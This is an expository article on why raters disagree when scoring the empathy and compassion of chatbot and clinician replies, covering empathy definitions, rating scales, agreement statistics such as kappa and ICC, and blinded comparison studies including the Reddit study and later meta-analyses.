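# Rater disagreement in judging the empathy and compassion of chatbot responses

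## What raters are asked to judge, and how their agreement is measured

In studies of chatbot empathy, rater disagreement is the spread of scores that different readers give the same reply. Researchers show a chatbot's answer to doctors, patients, paid online workers or other language models, ask how empathetic or compassionate it is, and compare the scores. The practice is recent. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, searched the literature up to November 2024 and found fifteen studies that compared chatbots with health professionals on empathy, fourteen of them published in 2024. Companies also train chatbots on human judgments of replies, so differences among raters can affect how chatbots respond.

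Two readers can easily disagree about a reply's empathy without either being clearly wrong, as in this invented example. A patient writes, "My biopsy letter says 'atypical cells' and the clinic can't see me for two weeks. Should I be scared?" A warm reply might read, "Two weeks is a long time to carry that phrase around, and anyone would be frightened. What has been going through your mind since the letter came?" A practical reply might read, "'Atypical' means that some cells looked unusual; it is not a diagnosis of cancer. Ring the clinic in the morning, ask the nurse what the full report says, and ask to go on the cancellation list." One reader gives the warm reply 5 out of 5 and the practical reply 2, because only the warm reply acknowledges the patient's fear. The other gives the warm reply 3 and the practical reply 5, because the warm reply leaves the patient about as frightened as before.

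### Empathy, compassion and what a reader perceives

Raters disagree partly because the word "empathy" covers several things. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) separates three components. Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding what another person feels. Emotional empathy is sharing the feeling while still knowing that it belongs to someone else. Motivational empathy, which psychologists often call empathic concern or compassion, is concern for the other person's welfare and a readiness to act on it. The warm reply shows a lot of understanding. The practical reply barely mentions feelings, but a reader may well see in it a readiness to act.

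Some clinical definitions put more weight on action. *How many patients are required to provide a high level of reliability* (Matsuhisa, Takahashi and colleagues, 2018) cites one by Mercer and Reynolds, under which an empathetic doctor understands the patient's situation and feelings, communicates that understanding and checks it, and then acts on it helpfully. Each of the two replies meets part of that definition.

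Compassion, in the sense closest to motivational empathy, is concern for someone's suffering together with the wish to relieve it. This is one of several definitions. *Dimension‐Specific Attentional Sensitivity in Fears of Compassion* lists accounts that treat compassion as a brief feeling in response to suffering, as a many-sided trait, or as a cultivated, mindful way of relating to suffering. It favors the psychologist Paul Gilbert's model, in which noticing suffering and acting to relieve it are separate components. A rater who sees compassion as a brief feeling will look for warmth in a reply, while one who shares Gilbert's view will also look for whether the reply offers help.

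Different definitions can lead to opposite judgments of the same phrase. *Cultivating Compassion and Reducing Stress and Mental Ill-Health in Employees* summarises a review that lists five elements of compassion, including an understanding that suffering is universal. Under that definition, raters might give a response credit for saying "Anyone would be frightened". But Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, report that expert raters marked a similar remark as dismissive because it generalised one person's trouble to everyone.

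Raters score perceived empathy, which is the empathy a reader attributes to a reply, whatever its author felt. They therefore don't need a view on whether a machine feels anything. Rubin and colleagues think that current systems will do quite well at recognising emotions but lack the other two components of empathy, since they share no feelings and give up nothing by caring. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, accept that a chatbot lacks the real capacity for empathy, but still find it reasonable to ask whether the person using it feels comforted and cared for. Kumar and colleagues likewise set aside empathy as a trait and look only at how words may make someone feel.

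### Who does the rating

The recipient is the person whose problem the reply addresses. Recipients are hard to study because each must have a real problem, describe it and read the answer. Each answer also has only one recipient, so there is no second recipient's judgment to compare. Most researchers instead use third-party raters, who score replies written to other people. Of the fifteen studies in the review by Howcroft and colleagues, eleven used health professionals as third-party raters, alone or alongside others.

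A proxy rater is a third party who answers as if they were the patient. In a 2024 study by Xu that the review includes, people with lupus scored answers to questions about lupus that were not their own. Proxies can be hard to distinguish from recipients. In three of the four experiments by Wenger and colleagues, participants imagined themselves in a written scene, such as arriving for a visit and learning that their father had died in his sleep, and then rated a reply to it. They used first-person statements such as "Reading this response makes me feel comforted", but they were proxies because the scene was imaginary. In the fourth experiment, participants used troubles from their own lives.

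Raters also differ in training. The three experts in the study by Kumar and colleagues were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had spent over a year reviewing empathy frameworks. All three also co-wrote the paper. A physician who rates replies can tell whether the sentence about atypical cells is accurate, but may never have learned a scheme for coding empathy. Kumar and colleagues also used LLM judges, which are large language models that score replies in place of a human rater. They gave each model an account of empathic communication, three examples with expert scores, and the same rating scales the humans used.

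### From a single question to a forced choice

Raters are most often asked one question, which they answer on a five-point scale. The wording of that question varies more than the shared label "empathy" suggests. According to Howcroft and colleagues, the raters for Ayers and colleagues in 2023 evaluated "the empathy or bedside manner provided". In studies from 2024, Armbruster's raters judged how "empathetic or friendly" a reply was, Guo's scored its compassion, and raters in He's study gave a single score for respect, communication, compassion and emotional connection. Yong's raters saw only the word "Empathy" and a ten-point scale. Li's study had no scale, and coders instead counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion. A breezy reply could score well on friendliness and badly on compassion, and both results would be listed as empathy in a review.

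Fourteen of the fifteen studies used unvalidated measures. The exception, by Maida, used the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, which patients normally fill in after seeing a doctor. CARE has ten items, each scored from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), so totals run from 10 to 50. *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients* notes that CARE's developers relate items 1 to 6 mainly to affective empathy and items 7 to 10 to cognitive and behavioural empathy, and that raters can mark any item "does not apply".

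That last option matters for chatbots because one of the behaviours on the CARE list is "letting you tell your story", and a single written reply cannot do that when the person has already finished telling it. The evidence that CARE works comes largely from patients leaving a consultation, so it does not automatically apply to Maida's raters, who were proxies reading text.

A coding scheme breaks the judgment into narrow questions, or sub-components. Kumar and colleagues compared four schemes with a total of 21 sub-components. EPITOME, a scheme for written mental-health support, has three. Raters judge, on three-point scales, whether the reply expresses warmth or concern, communicates an understanding of the person's experience, and tries to explore that experience. Empathetic Dialogues also has three, but two of them concern relevance and fluency. Perceived Empathy has nine, each on a seven-point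 scale. For six of these, the rater must predict how the reply would make the other person feel, such as understood or seen. Lend an Ear has six, each on a five-point scale. Three of these cover things a supporter should avoid, namely giving unsolicited advice, talking about oneself, and dismissing the other person's emotions.

The practical reply to the biopsy question would score differently under these schemes. Its instructions about ringing the clinic count as practical support under Perceived Empathy. Under Lend an Ear, they may lower its score if the rater decides that "Should I be scared?" was not a request for advice. EPITOME has no question about advice.

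Instead of using a scale, a researcher can ask which of two replies the rater prefers. Ovsyannikova, Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, collected both compassion ratings and preferences. A forced choice is useful because even a rater who scores everything low must choose one reply. But it doesn't show how large the difference was or what the preference was based on. Someone might choose a practical reply because it is more useful, yet find a warmer one more compassionate.

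Wenger and colleagues asked participants to pick from a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI" before reading anything. The participants' choices showed whom they wanted to hear from, which is different from how good they expected the text to be.

### Why two raters differ

Suppose one rater gives the warm reply a 5 and another gives it a 3. At least five things could lie behind the gap.

Some disagreement comes from careless or random error. Raters lose concentration or click the wrong box, and some scales make mistakes more likely. In a 2024 study by Meyer, reviewed by Howcroft and colleagues, raters used 1 for excellent and 6 for inadequate. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, tend not to read complex guidelines. With errors like these, the same rater might give a different score a week later. The errors don't consistently push scores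 up or down, so adding raters will reduce their effect.

Rater severity is a person's stable tendency to score low or high whatever the reply. A harsh rater and a lenient one can agree completely about which replies are better, yet never give the same reply the same score. If both have scored the same replies, an analyst can remove the difference in severity by subtracting each rater's average from their scores.

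Raters can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. One may take "empathetic" to mean that the reply shows an understanding of the patient's fear, while another takes it to mean that the reply shows concern for what happens next. These differences can look like differences in severity. Kumar and colleagues speculate that lay raters give credit for good intentions, while experts judge what the words convey. If so, the lay raters would look lenient because they had answered a different question. Narrower wording should help, and it helps most when raters can point to something specific in the text, such as a question that invites the patient to say more.

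A fourth source of disagreement is a difference in values or needs, which changes in wording cannot resolve. Rubin and colleagues place patients on two independent scales, the desire for practical tools and the desire for human connection. They add that a patient's position can shift during therapy, and that patients may misjudge their own needs. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025) adds that culture may affect how people express and experience empathy. Two raters can interpret an item the same way, read every word carefully, and still disagree because they would want different things from a reply if they received such a letter. Researchers probably should not try to remove this kind of disagreement, since it provides information about the people the replies are meant to help.

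Finally, raters may hold different beliefs about who wrote the response. Rubin and colleagues argue that human empathy means something to its recipient because it takes time and effort that the other person could have spent elsewhere, whereas a chatbot's reply takes almost none. A rater who thinks a machine wrote "two weeks is a long time to carry that phrase around" may discount the sentence for that reason. The label effect is the change in a rating when researchers change the stated author but not the text. Hiding the author does not fully solve the problem, because raters can still guess, and one may assume a nurse wrote the response while another assumes a chatbot did.

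### Putting a number on agreement

Inter-rater reliability is how much raters agree when scoring the same replies, beyond the agreement expected by chance. Several statistics are meant to measure it, and they differ in how they account for the sources of disagreement.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies to which both raters give the same score, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to match if each assigned scores at random in their usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

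Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa corrects this by charging for the size of the gap:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of replies that one rater scores $i$ and the other scores $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. This version is quadratically weighted because it squares the gap between the two scores, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. Kumar and colleagues rely mainly on this version because the degree of disagreement matters on a rating scale.

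Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and copes with missing scores:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores given to the same reply, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two scores drawn from the whole pool. The analyst decides how to measure disagreement, and the measure can count all differences equally or grow with the square of the gap between two scores.

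The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the replies themselves. For a single rater it has two main forms:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

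The term $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$ is the variance that severity causes. The agreement form counts it as a fault and the consistency form leaves it out.

A small example shows how much the result can depend on the choice of statistic. Rater A scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Rater B scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. B's score is always one point higher, so the correlation is exactly 1. The raters never give the same reply the same score, so $p_o$ is 0. Both use the scores 2, 3 and 4, each a quarter of the time, so $p_e = 3/16$, or 0.1875. Kappa is therefore $-0.1875/0.8125$, about $-0.23$, which is worse than chance.

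Quadratic weighting reverses the result. A's and B's scores differ by one point on every reply, so the average squared gap is 1. Across all sixteen ways of pairing one of A's scores with one of B's, the average squared gap is 3.5. Weighted kappa is therefore $1 - 1/3.5$, or about 0.71. For the ICC, the variance is 1.67 between replies and 0.50 between raters, and the error variance is zero.

| Statistic | Value | How it treats B's extra point |
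|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | No effect |
| Exact agreement | 0% | Full disagreement |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.23 | Full disagreement |
| Cohen's kappa, quadratic weights | 0.71 | Small disagreement |
| Krippendorff's alpha, all or nothing | −0.12 | Full disagreement |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared gaps | 0.71 | Small disagreement |
| ICC, single rater, consistency | 1.00 | No effect |
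| ICC, single rater, absolute agreement | 0.77 | Moderate penalty |

A researcher could therefore truthfully report that these two raters agree perfectly, agree fairly well, or agree less than expected by chance. Which report is useful depends on how the scores will be used. If both raters score every reply and only the ranking matters, B's leniency is harmless. But if each rater scores a different half of the replies, an ordinary reply scored by B will score higher than an equally ordinary one scored by A.

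Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing all the single-score forms of the ICC and comparing them, which can be more informative than picking one. If the values are nearly equal, the raters have no systematic bias. If the consistency form is higher than the agreement form, as it is here (1.00 versus 0.77), some raters are harsher than others.

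The verbal labels that researchers attach to these numbers deserve less trust than the numbers, because different scales label the same value differently. Kumar and colleagues follow a convention that calls a kappa of 0.60 or more "substantial", which includes the 0.71 for A and B. The cut-offs for alpha in *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of hospital pharmacists, would make the same 0.71 only moderate. An ICC of 0.77 is excellent on Cicchetti's scale, which that study also uses, but only good on Koo and Li's scale, which *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* adopts. Koo and Li also want authors to state which ICC they computed, whether it describes one rater or an average, and whether it measures agreement or consistency. An ICC is nearly impossible to interpret without those details. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the verbal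 labels are arbitrary and prefer to compare each pair of raters with the agreement experts reached on the same question.

All the chance-corrected figures also depend on how varied the replies are. Suppose two raters mark 100 replies as empathetic or not. Both say yes to 90 and no to 2, and they disagree on the other 8, with each rater saying yes to four of them. They agree on 92% of the replies, but kappa is only 0.29, because two raters who each say yes 94% of the time would agree on nearly 89% by chance. This could easily happen with chatbots that produce uniformly polite text.

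Studies of the CARE measure show the same dependence in practice. Matsuhisa and colleagues needed 38 patients per doctor to reach an ICC of 0.80 in Japan, compared with about 30 in an earlier Hong Kong study. They attributed the difference to the Hong Kong doctors' more varied stages of training, which spread out their average scores and made the doctors easier to distinguish.

### Reliable averages and valid scores

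Those 38 patients also show how unreliable individual ratings can produce a reliable average. Matsuhisa and colleagues analysed CARE forms from 252 patients of nine doctors at one university hospital. The variance was 6.942 between doctors and 66.030 between patients of the same doctor. With one patient per doctor, the ICC is 6.942 divided by the sum of the two, or about 0.10, so a single form is almost no help in identifying the more empathetic doctor. Averaging the ratings of $n$ patients per doctor reduces the patient variance to $66.030/n$. The ICC rises to 0.51 with ten patients and to 0.80 with 38.

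The Spearman–Brown formula states the same thing in general terms. If a single rater has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ comparable raters has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.095$ and $k = 38$, the result is again 0.80. Averaging cancels out the raters' individual quirks and keeps what they have in common. The ICC for an average can therefore be much higher than the ICC for a single rater on the same data, and a reader who confuses the two will misjudge how far two people agree.

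Each hospital patient scored their own consultation, so the large patient variance includes both real differences in how a doctor treated different people and differences in how people fill in forms.

The original English version of CARE had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, which can mislead in the same way if it is read as near-perfect agreement between patients. Alpha measures how closely the ten items correlate, so a high value means that a patient who scores one item high tends to score the others high. It doesn't measure whether two patients would agree, so a scale can have an alpha above 0.9 and a single-patient ICC of 0.10.

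Averaging has limits too. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, and adding raters does not reduce a bias they all share. *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that longer replies tended to get higher compassion scores. If raters reward length itself, the average of a thousand raters will be stable but will partly measure length. Averaging can also hide differences in what raters need. If half of a large group give the practical reply a 5 and half give it a 1, the result is a precise average of 3, even though no rater gave that score.

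This kind of stability is called reliability, while validity is whether a score measures the quality it is named for. Low reliability limits validity. In standard test theory, the correlation between an observed score and the long-run average it estimates is the square root of the reliability. For the Japanese doctors, that correlation is about 0.31 with one patient and 0.89 with 38. A highly reliable score can still be invalid, because the long-run average may measure the wrong thing. *Empathy AI in healthcare* gives the example of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a 28-item questionnaire that researchers treat as a test of empathy although it is not presented as one.

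It is also hard to decide what to check the score of a chatbot's reply against. One option is the recipient's own report. Matsuhisa and colleagues favor this in medicine, arguing that the patient's perception ultimately determines how well the encounter works between the two people. Another option is an expert's coding, but the expert may give a high score to a reply that the recipient disliked.

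Developers use the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts the score or preference a rater would give a new reply. They then train the chatbot to produce replies with higher predicted scores. The chatbot therefore learns from the raters' harshness, interpretations and beliefs, as well as from any empathy they perceived.

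## Blinded comparisons of chatbot and clinician replies

In a blinded comparison, researchers collect a clinician's reply and a chatbot's reply to the same patient question, hide who wrote which, and ask raters to score both. Differences in rater severity have little effect on the comparison, because a harsh rater marks both replies down and the difference between them remains. Raters can still disagree about which reply is better and by how much, and they often did in the studies below, although most of the researchers published only averages.

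### The Reddit study

Many later teams followed the design of *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers drew 195 exchanges at random from October 2022 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members where anyone can post a medical question and volunteers whose credentials moderators have checked can answer. In December 2022 they pasted each question into a fresh session of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and saved the reply. They deleted phrases that identified the chatbot, such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", and labelled the physician's and chatbot's replies 1 and 2 in random order.

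Three members of a team of five health professionals then read each exchange. They picked the better reply and scored each reply from 1 to 5 for the quality of its information and for empathy. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. The chatbot's replies averaged 3.65 for empathy, and the physicians' averaged 2.15. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

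Those two percentages depend on averaging. A reply counted as empathetic if its three scores averaged at least 4, which was true of 88 chatbot replies and nine physician replies. A reply scored 5, 5 and 2 would count, even though one reader thought it only slightly empathetic.

Ayers and colleagues published no kappa, alpha or ICC. They compared their task to judging figure skating, where no true score exists, and reasoned that disagreement among the raters would show up in the width of the confidence intervals. The width reflects both that disagreement and the ordinary variation from one reply to the next, so a reader cannot use it to work out how often two raters agreed.

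All three raters preferred the chatbot in four of the paper's six sample exchanges. They split two to one for the chatbot on a question about bleeding and a painful swelling, and two to one for the physician on a question about a cough that had lasted for weeks. In the cough exchange, the chatbot lost the vote despite having higher average ratings for both quality (4.00 against 3.67) and empathy (3.00 against 2.67). The physician had suggested a particular drug and raised the possibility of mild asthma, while the chatbot recommended fluids, a humidifier and a visit to a doctor. Perhaps two raters slightly preferred the physician's more specific answer and the third liked the chatbot's much more, which with only three raters could be enough to give the chatbot the higher average.

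The five raters were also authors of the paper. Ayers and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the untested rating scales and the lack of patients among the raters.

### How much of the gap is length

The chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. A quarter of the physicians' replies had 17 words or fewer, which left little room for anything except the medical point. Raters may therefore have judged the chatbot's replies more empathetic because they were longer, or because they seemed to have taken more time to write.

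Length affected the raters' preferences but did not guarantee a high empathy score. The chatbot's long reply to the question about bleeding listed possible causes from hemorrhoids to anal cancer, and the raters gave it 2.00 for empathy. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at physician replies longer than the median, the preference for the chatbot fell from 78.6% to 71.4%. For the longest quarter of physician replies, it fell to 62.0%. That quarter started at about 62 words, while three-quarters of the chatbot's replies had at least 168, so these data don't show how the raters would have chosen between two replies of the same length.

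Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, came closer to a fair test. They took 200 cancer questions from the same forum and told three chatbots to answer in about 125 words, the physicians' average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close to that length, but Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, did not. Three cancer and palliative care physicians then scored each reply from 1 to 5.

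| Author of the reply | Average words | Average empathy score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 125 | 2.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.28 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.62 |

The two chatbots whose replies averaged about the same length as the physicians' still scored 0.74 and 0.85 points higher, so length cannot be the whole explanation. It may be part of it, since the wordiest chatbot got the highest score, and longer replies tended to score higher for empathy among both the physicians' replies and Claude's. Even with similar average lengths, many short physician replies were probably compared with chatbot replies of around 140 words, because the physicians' replies varied in length much more than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

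A 2024 study by Soroudi, included in Howcroft and colleagues' review, varied the length of the chatbot's replies. Medical students scored full and brief ChatGPT answers to questions about breast reconstruction, alongside answers from plastic surgeons and other clinicians. The full and brief answers together scored significantly higher than the clinicians' (P < .001), but the brief ones alone did not (P = .125). That fits the idea that length inflates empathy scores, but the study was too imprecise to show that brevity removed the advantage, since its estimate for GPT-4 ranges from slightly worse than the clinicians to far better.

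### What the pooled average contains

Howcroft and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage for at least one chatbot in 13 of their 15 studies. They also pooled 13 studies, but not the same 13. The pool includes a dermatology study by Reynolds that favored the human doctors. It excludes the study by Chen and colleagues because they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. Including that study in either of the review's two model groups would have counted those questions twice.

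The pooled standardised mean difference is 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. This is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which lets analysts combine results from five-point and ten-point scales. Howcroft and colleagues translate 0.87 into about two points on a ten-point scale, or a 73% chance that a chatbot's reply will seem more empathetic than a practitioner's in a head-to-head comparison.

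The confidence interval describes only the uncertainty in the average, so it makes the literature look more settled than it is. The review's measure of inconsistency, I², was 97%, meaning that almost all the spread between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. Individual results ran from −0.99 in Reynolds's study to 2.08 in a study by Yong, where the humans were patient relations officers answering complaints. The review's figures for its nine GPT-4 studies can be used to calculate a 95% prediction interval for the true effect in a new GPT-4 study of the same general kind. That interval is about −0.1 to 2.1, so the new study could plausibly find anything from no advantage to a very large one.

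Some of the spread comes from how researchers measured empathy. Maida's study, the one that used the CARE questionnaire, had the smallest positive effect in the pool, at 0.15. Its raters scored ChatGPT's replies 1.38 points higher than the neurologists' replies, out of a possible 50. The questionnaire may not be the only reason for the small effect, since Maida also used just four patient emails and recruited people with multiple sclerosis as raters. Still, the large effects all come from scales the researchers devised themselves, and only three of the 15 teams reported any test of reliability.

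The review rated six studies at serious risk of bias and the other nine at moderate risk. One concern was the use of Reddit, because people who post there may be desperate for help they cannot get elsewhere, and the doctors who answer are strangers to them. Another was that in two studies a human expert checked the chatbot's output and blocked unsafe replies, so the raters never saw the chatbot working alone.

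In a second dermatology study, by Li, whether the dermatologists or the chatbot came out ahead depended on the measure. The dermatologists used more empathetic expressions overall than Med-PaLM 2, a language model built for medical questions, but the model used more of the expressions that the coders classed as compassion.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies and found a standardised mean difference of 1.02. At least three of the four were already in the earlier meta-analysis, so this later one adds limited independent support. The most informative study in the review, Yan (2025), found no difference. Across 1,578 paired evaluations of answers about inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT averaged 3.98 for empathy and gastroenterologists 3.95. In excerpts from consultations with several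 turns, the raters found ChatGPT less empathetic than the doctors.

### Better-prepared clinicians and a newer model

A chatbot's advantage also depends on which clinicians it is compared with. The physicians on Reddit were unpaid volunteers writing to strangers. *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead used 239 autism questions from DXY, a Chinese platform where patients pay for consultations. Three chief physicians scored the doctors' original replies and new ones from GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot. GPT-4 averaged 3.64 for empathy, the doctors 3.13 and ERNIE Bot 3.11. GPT-4's lead over the doctors was about half a point, a third of GPT-3.5's lead on Reddit. He, Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may take more care when patients are paying.

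The same three raters preferred the doctors' replies overall, choosing them in 46.9% of evaluations, compared with 34.9% for GPT-4's and 18.3% for ERNIE Bot's. They also found the doctors' replies more useful, for instance when a family wanted the names of specific Chinese books about autism.

In only two of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed did clinicians answer their own patients with access to their records. In Reynolds's dermatology study, the chatbot scored lower than the clinicians. In Small's study, it scored higher, but the standardised mean difference was 0.48, well below the average. Two studies prove little, but both results would be expected if knowing the patient helps a clinician write warmly.

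Nearly all of this evidence concerns GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have overtaken. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (Kokita, Haruna and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 15 questions that a patient or relative might ask, based on three scenarios about patients near death in intensive care. One group of intensive-care doctors answered unaided, GPT-5 answered from a fixed prompt that stressed medical accuracy and empathy, and other intensive-care doctors revised drafts from GPT-5. All the doctors had more than ten years' experience, and the researchers told them to write with empathy. Fifteen physicians, 15 nurses and 15 people from outside healthcare then scored all 45 replies.

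In the main analysis, raters saw no significant difference in empathy between GPT-5 and the unaided doctors. Health professionals gave each a median score of 3.2, while lay raters gave GPT-5 a median of 3.3 and the doctors 3.0. In a supplementary model that used every individual rating, lay raters slightly favored GPT-5, by 0.22 points. Both groups rated the revised drafts far higher, at 4.3 and 4.1. But these drafts had gone through two stages of writing, and the extra stage may have helped as much as the chatbot did. Kokita and colleagues did not include replies that one doctor had drafted and another had revised.

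In this study, unlike the Reddit comparison, the chatbot wrote shorter replies than the doctors. GPT-5's replies had a median of 234 Japanese characters, and the unaided doctors' had a median of 336. Length probably doesn't explain why the chatbot lost its lead, because the results barely changed when Kokita and colleagues adjusted for it, and longer replies did not score higher. Experienced doctors who knew that they should sound empathetic may have written better replies than busy volunteers on a forum. GPT-3.5's large lead on Reddit may therefore reflect the volunteers' circumstances as much as the chatbot itself.

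### Where rater groups part

Most studies so far report one verdict for each pair of replies. A few researchers showed the same replies to different kinds of raters, whose verdicts did not always match.

The evidence for some of these splits is weaker than it looks. In Reynolds's study, physicians found the dermatologists' replies significantly more empathetic than ChatGPT's (P = .001), while raters who were not physicians leaned the same way without reaching significance (P = .09). Establishing that the two groups disagreed would require testing the difference between them directly, because the same gap can produce a weaker P value in a smaller or more varied group. In Guo's study of thyroid questions, patients and surgeons both rated GPT-4 above the surgeons who had answered, with P values below .001 for the patients and .007 for the surgeons. Howcroft and colleagues call the patients'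 gap larger "in statistical terms", which describes the strength of the evidence and not necessarily the size of the gap.

In Xu's study of lupus questions, rheumatologists and people with lupus scored replies from 0 to 10, in Chinese and in English. The table shows how many points higher GPT-4's replies scored than those written by rheumatologists.

| Language | Rheumatologists as raters | People with lupus as raters |
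|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.48 (P < .001) | 0.18 (P = .249) |
| English | 0.13 (P = .80) | 1.32 (P < .001) |

The chatbot impressed doctors more than patients in the Chinese half of the comparison, but the reverse was true in the English half. Translation may have changed the tone of the replies, or the people who rated each language may have had different expectations. The meta-analysis combines these results into one modest effect of 0.23, which describes neither the English-language patients, who saw a clear advantage, nor the English-language doctors, who saw almost none.

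In other studies the groups agreed. Armbruster's team reported in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* that patients found GPT-4 more empathetic than a panel of expert physicians (averages of 4.18 and 2.70), and medical specialists who rated the same answers agreed. Women gave GPT-4 slightly higher scores than men did (4.46 against 4.14), but this difference was barely significant and much smaller than the gap between GPT-4 and the experts. Richter and colleagues note that college-educated participants in Maida's study were somewhat less likely than others to prefer ChatGPT's answers.

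Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the sharpest split among raters in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*. They collected 4,257 text consultations between cancer patients and 17 oncologists across China and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. They sorted the consultations into patient education, such as explaining a scan result, and medical decision-making, such as choosing a treatment. A panel of three oncologists and a panel of 20 cancer patients scored the empathy of both sets of replies on a five-point scale from "poor" to "excellent". Two of the 20 patients scored each consultation, as proxies for the patients who had written the messages.

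The table gives the share of replies that each panel rated "great" or "excellent". The last column is GPT-4's average rating minus the doctors' average, calculated from the published counts with "poor" as 1 and "excellent" as 5.

| Type of message | Panel | Doctors' replies | GPT-4's replies | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient education | Oncologists | 6% | 76% | +1.53 |
| Patient education | Patients | 62% | 57% | −0.06 |
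| Decision-making | Oncologists | 30% | 47% | +0.31 |
| Decision-making | Patients | 70% | 17% | −1.37 |

Bai and colleagues write that the patients consistently favored the physicians, but this overstates the difference for education messages, where the average ratings were nearly equal. The patients rated more of the doctors' replies "excellent" than GPT-4's (27% against 16%), but they also rated more of them "poor" or "fair" (16% against 8%). They seem to have found the doctors uneven and GPT-4 reliably decent. For decision-making messages, the panels' ratings differed greatly.

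For both types of message, patients scored the doctors' replies higher than the oncologists did and GPT-4's replies lower. A difference in severity cannot explain this, because the more generous panel would have scored both sets of replies higher, so the panels must have weighed different things.

Trust is one possible explanation for the disagreement. The patients rated 93% of the doctors' decision-making replies at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 51% of GPT-4's. Yet the oncologists judged 97% of GPT-4's decision-making replies fully accurate, about one percentage point below the doctors'. Perhaps a patient who doubts the advice also finds the kind words insincere, while an oncologist can check the advice and score the tone separately.

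Bai and colleagues offer another explanation, which they did not test. GPT-4 added psychological comfort, lifestyle tips and reminders about check-ups. They suspect that the oncologists read this thoroughness as empathy, while the patients had trouble finding the answer to their question. Missing information may also have lowered the ratings patients gave GPT-4. Patients writing to their own oncologist often left out their treatment history because the oncologist knew it. Without that history, GPT-4 might give dietary advice to someone who complained of nausea during chemotherapy, and a fellow patient could easily read that as not listening.

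### Agreement within a group

Raters from the same group can also disagree, but most of these studies don't show how much. Bai and colleagues had two oncologists score independently and settle any differences with a senior colleague before the analysis, so the final scores don't show how much the two disagreed. They averaged the two patient raters' scores and did not report how often those raters agreed.

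Two teams published figures for empathy, and the figures look incompatible. He and colleagues reported an ICC of 0.863 for their three chief physicians. Kokita and colleagues reported 0.283 for health professionals and 0.282 for lay raters. Part of the contrast may be an artefact of which ICC each team chose. Kokita and colleagues specify theirs as the single-rater, absolute-agreement form. He and colleagues do not specify the form at all. If 0.863 describes the average of their three raters, the Spearman–Brown formula run backwards gives the reliability of one:

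$$r = \frac{r_k}{k - (k-1)\,r_k} = \frac{0.863}{3 - 2 \times 0.863} \approx 0.68$$

If the figure already describes a single rater, the value for the average of three raters would be 0.95. He and colleagues also call the result "repeatability", which often means that the same rater gives the same score twice. If they meant that, the figure would not measure whether the three physicians agreed.

Even 0.68 is well above 0.28, so if the figure does measure agreement between raters, the choice of statistic cannot explain the whole gap. He and colleagues used three senior doctors from neighbouring specialties, all of whom also co-wrote the paper. These raters were given a paragraph defining empathy and shown replies from a wide mix of doctors and two chatbots of unequal quality. Kokita and colleagues recruited physicians, nurses and lay people with varied backgrounds and showed them 45 replies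 that were all written to be empathetic, so the replies probably varied less, which would lower the ICC.

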